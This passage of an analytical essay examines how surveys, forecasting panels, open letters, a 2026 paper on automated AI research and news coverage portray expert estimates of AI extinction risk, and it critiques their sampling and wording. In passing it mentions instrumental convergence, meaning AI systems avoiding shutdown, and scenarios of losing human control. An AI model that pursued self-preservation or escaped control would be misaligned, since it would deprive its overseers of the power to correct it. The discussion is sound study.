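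The median superforecaster in the tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe of the second kind by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%. LEAP's figures are 2.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. The lower expert figure may reflect who was asked rather than a change of opinion, because the two groups of experts were made up of different people. An economist on LEAP's panel would hardly have qualified as an AI specialist in 2022. Also, 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, and those who stayed may well have cared more about existential risk than those who left.

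Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in the summer of 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the result also came more than a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

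This counts against both groups as judges of how fast AI improves under Goldman's test of track records, and more heavily against the superforecasters. It is much weaker evidence about their judgement of catastrophe, since a person can misjudge a mathematics contest and still be right that societies usually react to danger in time. But the two questions are related. According to Insider.gr, both groups in LEAP roughly doubled their estimates of catastrophe when they had to assume rapid progress. A forecaster who has learned that AI is advancing faster than she expected should therefore raise her estimate somewhat. The superforecasters' median for 2030 rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026, from 0.01% to 0.1%, although less time remained, but their median for 2100 barely moved. This is a reason not to treat 2.4% as the verdict of people who have been right about AI so far, though it doesn't prove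 inconsistency, because the panels may not contain the same people.

### Groups that formed around the worry

The highest group estimates come from people who had met to discuss the subject. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

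The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague would also count. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that such a future might not be bad. Reporting that safety leaders see a one-in-four chance that AI kills everyone therefore misstates both the cause and the outcome covered by their estimates.

The organisers warned that the sample, drawn from a summit on existential security, probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve their attention. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then recommended memos by central members of the same circle before polling everyone. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

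The same goes for the Harvard audience, whose average estimate before the talk was above 50%. The self-selection is easier to see in their answers to a second question. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 poll. The comparison is imperfect because most of the audience didn't belong to the university and the two surveys were two years apart. Still, the gap is so large that the event's title probably contributed to it.

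*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety specialists, similarly warns that everyone interviewed already accepted, at least to some degree, that AI is an existential risk. Polls of such people can show how large safety specialists think the risk is, but not how many AI researchers share the concern.

### Experts who don't know the arguments by name

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated whether AI experts who dismiss catastrophic risk have studied the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work.

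Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off, because those help with almost any goal. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Still, most of these experts couldn't claim to know even a little about an idea that safety researchers consider basic.

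The people least familiar with AI safety terms were also the least concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

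His data support this only weakly. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even this weak correlation may come mainly from the safety researchers, who were ten people at most. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. If the safety researchers also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, as one would expect of people who work on the subject, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to the views of the other hundred respondents.

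Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has considered the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them must have reached the idea without knowing the term. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse Field's argument and just as easily attribute their worry to not knowing how the systems work.

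Both sides of the debate can cite this survey. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least one in five must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

### Inside the laboratories and outside them

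Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, with each generation designing a better successor. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

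Those numbers call for caution because Field and his co-authors found the 182 people they invited partly by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" and partly through personal recommendations. They say they aren't making claims about a consensus. In the interviews, employees of leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive.

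The interviewees offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that staff had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and one said that anybody who raised these scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others said that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. If all these explanations are true, as they could be, academics understate their concern, company staff overstate theirs, and the two groups would differ somewhat even if they had seen the same evidence.

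People can expect explosive growth without expecting extinction, and the interviewers didn't collect a probability of extinction. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published interviews in which some people gave a probability. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

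Palisade had filmed 22 people and at first published 12. SMARTmania reported that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, whose resignation had set off that month's debate. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her.

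The videos show that some people who build these systems fear them. But a company with thousands of employees could supply a dozen frightened people whether 1% or 60% of its staff were frightened, so the videos don't help to estimate the share. Researchers could estimate it with an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff.

### Does study raise concern, or do the concerned choose to study?

Here are the groups' results alongside those from the latest ESPAI round. They don't form a ranking, because the questions differ in the event, the deadline and what respondents had to assume.

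| Group | Size | Recruitment | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, 2024 | 1,489 across three versions | Authors at six publication venues | Do AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? (general version, no deadline) | Median 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 277 in an earlier wave | Panel from computer science, industry, economics and think tanks | Does AI directly cause over 10% of humanity to die within five years? (by 2100) | Median 5% |
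| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 58 in an earlier wave | Record of accurate forecasts | Same as LEAP experts | Median 2.4% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Some of 89 experts | Fields relevant to existential risk | Does AI cause at least 10% of humanity to die within five years? (by 2100) | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 80 | Record of accurate forecasts | Same as the tournament's AI specialists | Median 2.13% |
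| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Invitation to an event on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause? | Median 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk, 2026 | 89 | Choice to attend | Do AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded? | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Field's experts | 111 | Email, mostly to NeurIPS authors | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agree |
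| Field and colleagues' interviewees, 2025 | 25 | Papers, workshops and personal contacts | Open discussion of automated AI research | 20 name it among the most severe and urgent risks |
| Palisade's interviewees, 2026 | 12 published of 22 | Palisade's contacts | Open interviews about AI's dangers | Individual figures from "at least 10%" to about 50% |

The format of a forecasting question can affect the answers as much as its subject does. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks in the years 2025 to 2030. The experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two studies may have defined catastrophe differently, but listing five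 levels also encourages people to put a few points on each.

Differences between the questions can't fully explain the gap in estimates, because experts gave higher figures than superforecasters when both answered the same question. People who work on AI risk tend to be more worried about it than people who don't, perhaps because the arguments are good and studying them makes people concerned, or perhaps because people who are already concerned choose to study them. If the first explanation is right, the specialists' concern is evidence of danger, roughly as engineers' concern about a bridge is, but if the second is right, it shows little more than who chose to enter the field.

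A single survey can't show whether worried people go into safety research or whether going into safety research makes people worried. In one hypothetical group of 1,000 graduate students, 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 900 put it at 2%. Fifty of the worried students and ten of the others go into safety research. The median estimate is then 20% among safety researchers and 2% among everyone else, although nobody has changed their mind. In a second group, all 1,000 students start at 2%, 60 go into safety research by chance, and 50 of those 60 find the arguments convincing and move to 20%. The medians are the same as in the first group.

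The Harvard event comes closer to an answer, because the same people gave estimates before and after it. Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is consistent with the arguments persuading people when they first hear them and having little further effect.

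This is also what we would expect if a good speaker can persuade newcomers of whatever he argues. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper about the event, gave the talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. Before the event, attendees who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. That is weaker evidence against the idea that study raises concern than it seems, because newcomers who give up an evening for a talk on human extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers.

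Other attempts to change minds have mostly failed. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the 2022 tournament, few participants updated their views, even though persuasion was part of the design. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts the concerned group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, but neither moved far towards the other. These sceptics can't have been sceptical merely because nobody had explained the arguments to them. But the institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly, and they are presumably the hardest to persuade.

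On this evidence, self-selection clearly plays a part and may well be the larger influence. Nobody has shown whether serious study makes people permanently more worried.

An experiment could test this, and Field's survey included a small version of one. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, and they spent less than five minutes on it.

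A better experiment would begin with researchers who hadn't chosen the subject, such as those in ESPAI's sampling frame. The organisers would offer to pay them for several weeks of reading about AI, without announcing the topic, and record their estimates of the danger before they started. They would then randomly assign people to four courses: the strongest case for the danger, the strongest case against it, both cases with each side's replies, or an unrelated question in AI. The two-sided course matters most. If the one-sided courses moved people in opposite directions and the two-sided course moved nobody, the experiment would show only that people can be persuaded. If people who took the two-sided course became more worried than those who read about the unrelated question, and still were a year later, that would show that study does raise concern. The organisers would also have to keep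 surveying people who quit, because dropping out is another form of self-selection.

Each course would need about 390 participants to answer to the end for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. Four courses would need about 1,560, almost exactly as many as AI Impacts analysed in its latest round.

A cheaper method would be to survey doctoral students in machine learning before they specialize and repeat the questions every year. If those who went on to safety research already gave higher estimates of the risk than their classmates in the first year, then people who were already more worried chose the field. If the gap appeared only later, something about the work changed their minds, though it might be the influence of worried colleagues rather than the arguments.

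## Open letters, joint statements and multi-author papers

Organisers of an open letter write a statement and then collect the names of people who agree with it, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask and count every answer, including disagreement. Journalists use both to report what scientists think, but a letter often makes a better story because readers recognise some of the signatories.

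### What a signature can show

A signature shows that a person endorsed a particular text. If the text mentions extinction and the signer works on AI, the signature is evidence that some AI researchers warn of extinction, and it refutes the claim that no serious scientist does. It can't show what share of the field agrees.

Suppose 300 AI researchers sign a statement. The published list would look the same whether the organisers had asked 320 people or 20,000, which is about how many AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. Almost everyone asked would have signed in the first case, but only 1.5% in the second. Organisers don't normally say how many people declined, and a web form that anyone can fill in has no list of invitees. The 1.5% also wouldn't be the share who agree, because some people who didn't sign would think the statement false, but others would dislike a phrase in it, worry about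 their employer or never open the email.

Hinton did not sign the first of the four texts below, the pause letter of March 2023. After leaving Google, he told the New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise the company publicly while he worked there. His other reason was that a halt in America wouldn't stop work in China. Ten weeks after the pause letter, his name was at the top of a statement about extinction, so his absence in March did not mean he wasn't worried.

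People who sign an open letter can be less worried than its text suggests. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories of the pause letter about their motives and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity, and many didn't expect the pause to happen.

### Four texts, from March 2023 to July 2026

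The Future of Life Institute published the **pause letter** on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Besides "loss of control of our civilization", the risks it raised included propaganda and lost jobs.

Anyone could sign on the institute's website, and pranksters added false names, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. LeCun's name also appeared, but he said he hadn't signed. The institute then held back new names until it had checked them. The number of signatures eventually passed 30,000. The Los Angeles Times (2023) described the signatories as Elon Musk and "numerous others working in the field", which fits Bengio and Russell but not the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed early.

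The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories agree that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the list is more reliable than the early list for the pause letter.

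The sentence is 22 words long, contains no probability, deadline or policy, and doesn't mention superintelligence. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 50%. This breadth helped the organisers collect a wide range of signatures, but it also limits what can be inferred from them. The signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction", in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

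The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph, as the last of several concerns that begin with economic obsolescence. Someone could sign out of concern for jobs or civil liberties without believing in the extinction risk.

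The number of signatures has grown over time. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on the first day, although its text describes the signatories as AI experts and public figures. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total can't be used as a count of scientists. If all 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had signed, they would make up only 4% of it.

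The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, lists five supporters as Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led a campaign against nuclear weapons that won the Peace Prize as an organisation. Only Hinton made his name in AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the announcement that "experts want to ban it". Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Since two prominent supporters described the request so differently, the other signatories probably didn't all have the same policy in mind.

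Employees of AI companies published **"Pacing the Frontier"** on 28 July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The employees want governments to be able to slow AI down together, and to verify that everyone is doing so, once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Notebookcheck notes that they did not ask for anything to be shut down immediately, so the headline of 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* is a little too strong. The employees did warn of a "real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it.

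*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Readers can't check nearly a quarter of the signatures because 267 people signed anonymously. Fortune (2026) named several senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

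This is the only one of the four texts whose signatures can be compared with an obvious total, the number of people each company employs. The comparison would still be crude, because most of Google's well over 100,000 employees have nothing to do with its most advanced models. Employees' reasons to sign or hold back also differed between companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive's name was on the letter. At OpenAI, Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signed a text that her management had helped to write took less of a risk than a whistleblower, so her signature is weaker evidence of how worried she was.

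### Counting the signatories of the 2023 sentence

The Center for AI Safety displays fifty names most prominently on its page, labeling slightly more than half "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures". The table below sorts the same people by their listed job titles. It counts company chief executives, presidents, vice presidents, and chief technology or operating officers as executives, even if the center labels them AI scientists.

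| Occupation | Of 50 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 26 | Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever |
| Company executive | 12 | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mira Murati |
| Scientist or scholar in another field | 6 | Climate scientist Alan Robock, legal scholar Laurence Tribe |
| Politician, campaigner or other public figure | 6 | Congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates |

On this count, AI researchers outnumber executives 26 to 12. But six of the researchers were also founders or chief scientists of AI companies, and a seventh, Eric Horvitz, was chief scientific officer of Microsoft. If those seven count as executives instead, the two groups are equal, with 19 each. Altogether, 20 of the 50 people held posts at companies that develop AI.

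The organisers chose the order of the names, so the top fifty aren't a random sample, but they aren't very different from the rest of the upper part of the list. Of the next hundred people on a longer copy, the Center for AI Safety labelled fifty as AI scientists. It also gave that label to slightly more than half of the first fifty people on a copy of the page from 31 May 2023, the day after its release.

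Some of the labels are odd. The center's list of AI scientists includes a director of marketing science at Meta and the podcaster Lex Fridman, who gave his position as research scientist at MIT. Its "other notable figures" include the chair of computer science at Stanford. A journalist who copied the labels without checking the job titles would have repeated these choices.

Press descriptions of this mixture varied in accuracy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentioned only executives in its headline, although they were a quarter of the fifty, or two fifths on the wider count. The article accurately listed researchers, executives, experts and "other personalities". AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* named the two largest groups in the right order. The Los Angeles Times wrote of "AI-involved business leaders and academics", which is also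 fair, but leaves out the politicians and suggests that all the academics worked on AI.

ABC gave the least accurate description, reporting that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". No leaders from Meta had signed, as the center acknowledged in its press release and The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported at the time. A few Meta employees did sign, so we can't infer from the company's position what everyone there thought.

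Several people on the list also appear in later stories. Hinton, Christiano and Hubinger, whose warnings Semafor reported in September 2026, had all signed in 2023. So had Geoffrey Irving, Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong, who spoke in Palisade's videos. A reader who sees the letter, the news story and the videos may think that three separate groups of scientists have spoken. Katja Grace also signed, which is relevant to anyone who uses her survey of AI researchers, though it doesn't change what her respondents answered.

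### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, a group that included Hinton and Bengio published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Unlike an open letter, a paper has to set out an argument that others can examine. This one argues that AI systems could take over AI research and so compress years of progress into months or less.

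They start from the small number of researchers, only thousands, who develop the most advanced models today. Once AI systems can do the same job, a company can run many copies of them at once, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better ones, which would do the next round of research even faster. The group calls this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

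The paper cites figures from the companies as evidence that the process has begun. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports two from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI's share of research and development work done with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures show that AI contributes a lot, but not that an explosion will follow, because a company can automate a quarter of its research tasks without being able to automate the rest.

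Chan and his co-authors evidently regard the question as open. They call their evidence preliminary and say that "some experts" expect full automation within a few years. InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), relying on Axios, lists three obstacles that could slow or prevent the process: limited hardware, research tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns. According to the paper's summary, the feedback loop could overcome the last two.

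They list three dangers: AI that develops faster than society can adapt, a loss of human control, and a lead in AI that lets one company or state escape the usual checks on its power. They treat extinction as the extreme result of losing control. They ask governments to place auditors inside the companies, consider limiting how fast AI's abilities grow, and prepare emergency plans. None of this is a claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, and the published summary gives no probability of extinction.

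Some coverage dropped the original hedges. Stan wrote that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In South Korea, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reported that the researchers thought most such projects could be automated within two years. This version omitted "tentative" and added "most". Both articles described every author as an AI researcher, although Hilary Greaves is a philosopher and Anton Korinek is an economist. Olson (2026), in *Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, called them "AI pioneers" and "top minds".

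At least four of the 22 authors work for AI companies. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, is also Meta's vice president of AI research. They wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers didn't endorse the text, but they still have a financial interest in how the public sees AI. The text could help or hurt that interest, since the idea that one company could command millions of artificial researchers might excite investors, while auditors and speed limits would cost the company money.

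The paper adds more argument than new support. Of the twelve authors named on the summary page, at least seven had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, and Pachocki and Clark had signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months before the paper.

### The dissenters and their own statements

The first organised reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cited. In a statement of 31 March 2023, they objected that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted regulation, but of the companies'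 present conduct.

Tegmark replied through Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper implied only that its authors supported the sentence in question. The pause letter did mention propaganda and jobs, which supports his point about the risks. The four critics may still be right that legislators have limited attention and that a letter about losing control of civilisation will take up much of it. They don't argue that extinction is impossible, so people who quote their statement against reports of the danger should use only its claim about priorities.

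Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the letter together in an online discussion a week later. Ng argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they didn't understand and that could improve education and health care. LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research. He argued that nobody could make human-level AI safe before there was a design for it, just as nobody can fit seat belts to a car that doesn't exist.

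"Pacing the Frontier" later conceded part of Ng's point by asking for government help precisely because no company wants to be the first to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi gives the usual answer to LeCun, that if nobody prepares for a slowdown in advance, it will be too late when one is needed. This is a good reason to prepare early for a danger one already takes seriously, but it won't persuade someone who thinks, as LeCun did, that the dangerous machine is far off.

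Ng also rejected the sentence on extinction. He said the real threats to large parts of humanity were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and he wanted AI to advance faster because he expected it to help with all of them. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton answered that his own case did not fit this explanation, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were helping such companies without meaning to.

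Ng's theory could explain why some executives signed, but it is a poor explanation for the 17 AI researchers among the fifty who listed no company post, although a few of them may have had other ties to industry. The dissenters had interests too. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on open AI, while Ng ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

Opponents of the warnings have also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter stating that AI is not an existential threat to humanity and will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. More than 1,300 people signed, outnumbering the AI scientists on the Center for AI Safety's list. This doesn't show that the field agrees with them, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign either text, and the BCS signatories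 came from business and public bodies as well as universities.

Other statements cited as dissent address a different question, whether AI models should be openly available. LeCun and Ng signed a letter organised by the Mozilla Foundation in October 2023, which argued that keeping AI models under tight private control is a dangerous way to seek safety. Another letter defended openly available models in July 2026, and Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. According to The Next Web, some companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" had championed openness only days before. A person can support open models and also fear a loss of control, so signing a letter about one issue is weak evidence of their view on the other.

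LeCun did not co-write the September 2026 paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which cited the Guardian. Given his record, he would probably have refused an invitation, but his absence doesn't show whether he received one.

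## How news media use the words scientist, researcher and expert

People who sign an open letter usually supply their own job titles, but journalists choose how to describe the people they quote. Readers who have never heard of those people have little else to judge them by. In September 2026, many outlets described the same few people within days of one another, so their descriptions are easy to compare.

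### The week of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. He also claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios reported more than 110 million views that week, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* later reported 164.8 million.

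Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Besides his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes this point in the summary at the top of the story. *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* (TechCentral.ie) reports that a third employee, Samuel Marks, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior staff are generally more worried than junior staff.

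On Wednesday the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he, too, put the chance above 10%. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", and when she checked that she had heard him correctly, he said yes. "Wow... oh my God," she replied. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also printed the caveat he gave straight after the figure, that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The BBC programme's post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, included the 10%, the "Yes" and the "Wow" but omitted the caveat.

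Other details changed as news outlets repeated the story. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reported in its headline that Hinton had brought forward his estimates of the risk of human extinction. Hinton had said that his estimate used to be 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and was now perhaps 10 or less. Those figures almost certainly refer to the arrival of AI that is smarter than people, since he gave the same "30 to 50 years" for that in 2023.

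In an interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper, Coxon said there is no risk of extinction right now because current models aren't intelligent enough, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told WIRED that "the consensus is that the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". He was repeating what colleagues at Anthropic had said, but a reader who saw only the quotation could easily think he meant the consensus of AI researchers.

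Objections came quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied on 10 September with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly asked who Coxon and Hubinger were and had assumed that the makers of a technology know best. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) described readers as "uncomfortably short on answers".

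### One man, from "employee" to "leading expert"

| Outlet or writer | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times | One of five "leading AI experts" | One of the same five |
| CBS News | "Anthropic researcher" | "A lead researcher" |
| Axios | "An Anthropic researcher who previously worked at OpenAI" | Leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team |
| AFP, in Prothom Alo | "A 27-year-old researcher" | "Safety executive" |
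| CNN, in Scripps News | "An Anthropic employee" | "Another Anthropic worker" |
| Ball | "A junior researcher" | "Another Anthropic researcher" |
| Marcus | An "ex-OpenAI/ex-Anthropic employee" and apparent "Doomer" | "A current Anthropic employee" |

Most of these descriptions are defensible, but they leave very different impressions. Someone who read only CNN's report would think that two staff members had become alarmed, while someone who read only International Business Times would think that two leading authorities had joined Hinton and Bengio. "Safety executive" suggests a manager with a business to protect, whereas "top safety researcher", used by the BBC and repeated in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), suggests a scholar. Hubinger's title, Alignment Science Lead, could support either description.

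Some of Coxon's critics went further than "junior" and called him entry-level. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, called that absurd because Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years. "Leading" is also hard to justify. A plain account such as Axios's is longer than a one-word label, but readers can learn from it what Coxon could have seen for himself.

The words "doomer" and "sceptic" describe a person's opinion without telling readers about that person's qualifications or knowledge. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* used "inside-AI doomers" for people it had also called "AI and data scientists", and "sceptic" for Marcus.

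### Ten people and their interests

News reports seldom mentioned degrees, so people's jobs and interests are easier to compare. CNN interviewed five people for the report on Scripps News and gave the degrees of only one, Eric Xing. International Business Times called Coxon "a Cambridge-trained mathematician", but its article on the five experts gave no degrees.

| Person | Description in the coverage | Post and field | Financial or organisational interest |
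|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Godfather of AI" in NDTV | Machine learning; left Google in 2023 | Former Google employee |
| Yoshua Bengio | "Leading AI expert" in International Business Times | Computer science; chairs the International AI Safety Report | Founded LawZero, a non-profit working on safe AI |
| Stuart Russell | "Prominent voice on AI safety" in Prothom Alo | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Founded a research centre on AI safety there |
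| Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Leading AI expert" in International Business Times | AI alignment; co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Co-wrote a bestseller about extinction |
| Nate Soares | Among the "leading AI Cassandras" in Scripps News | AI alignment; president of the same institute | Co-wrote the same book |
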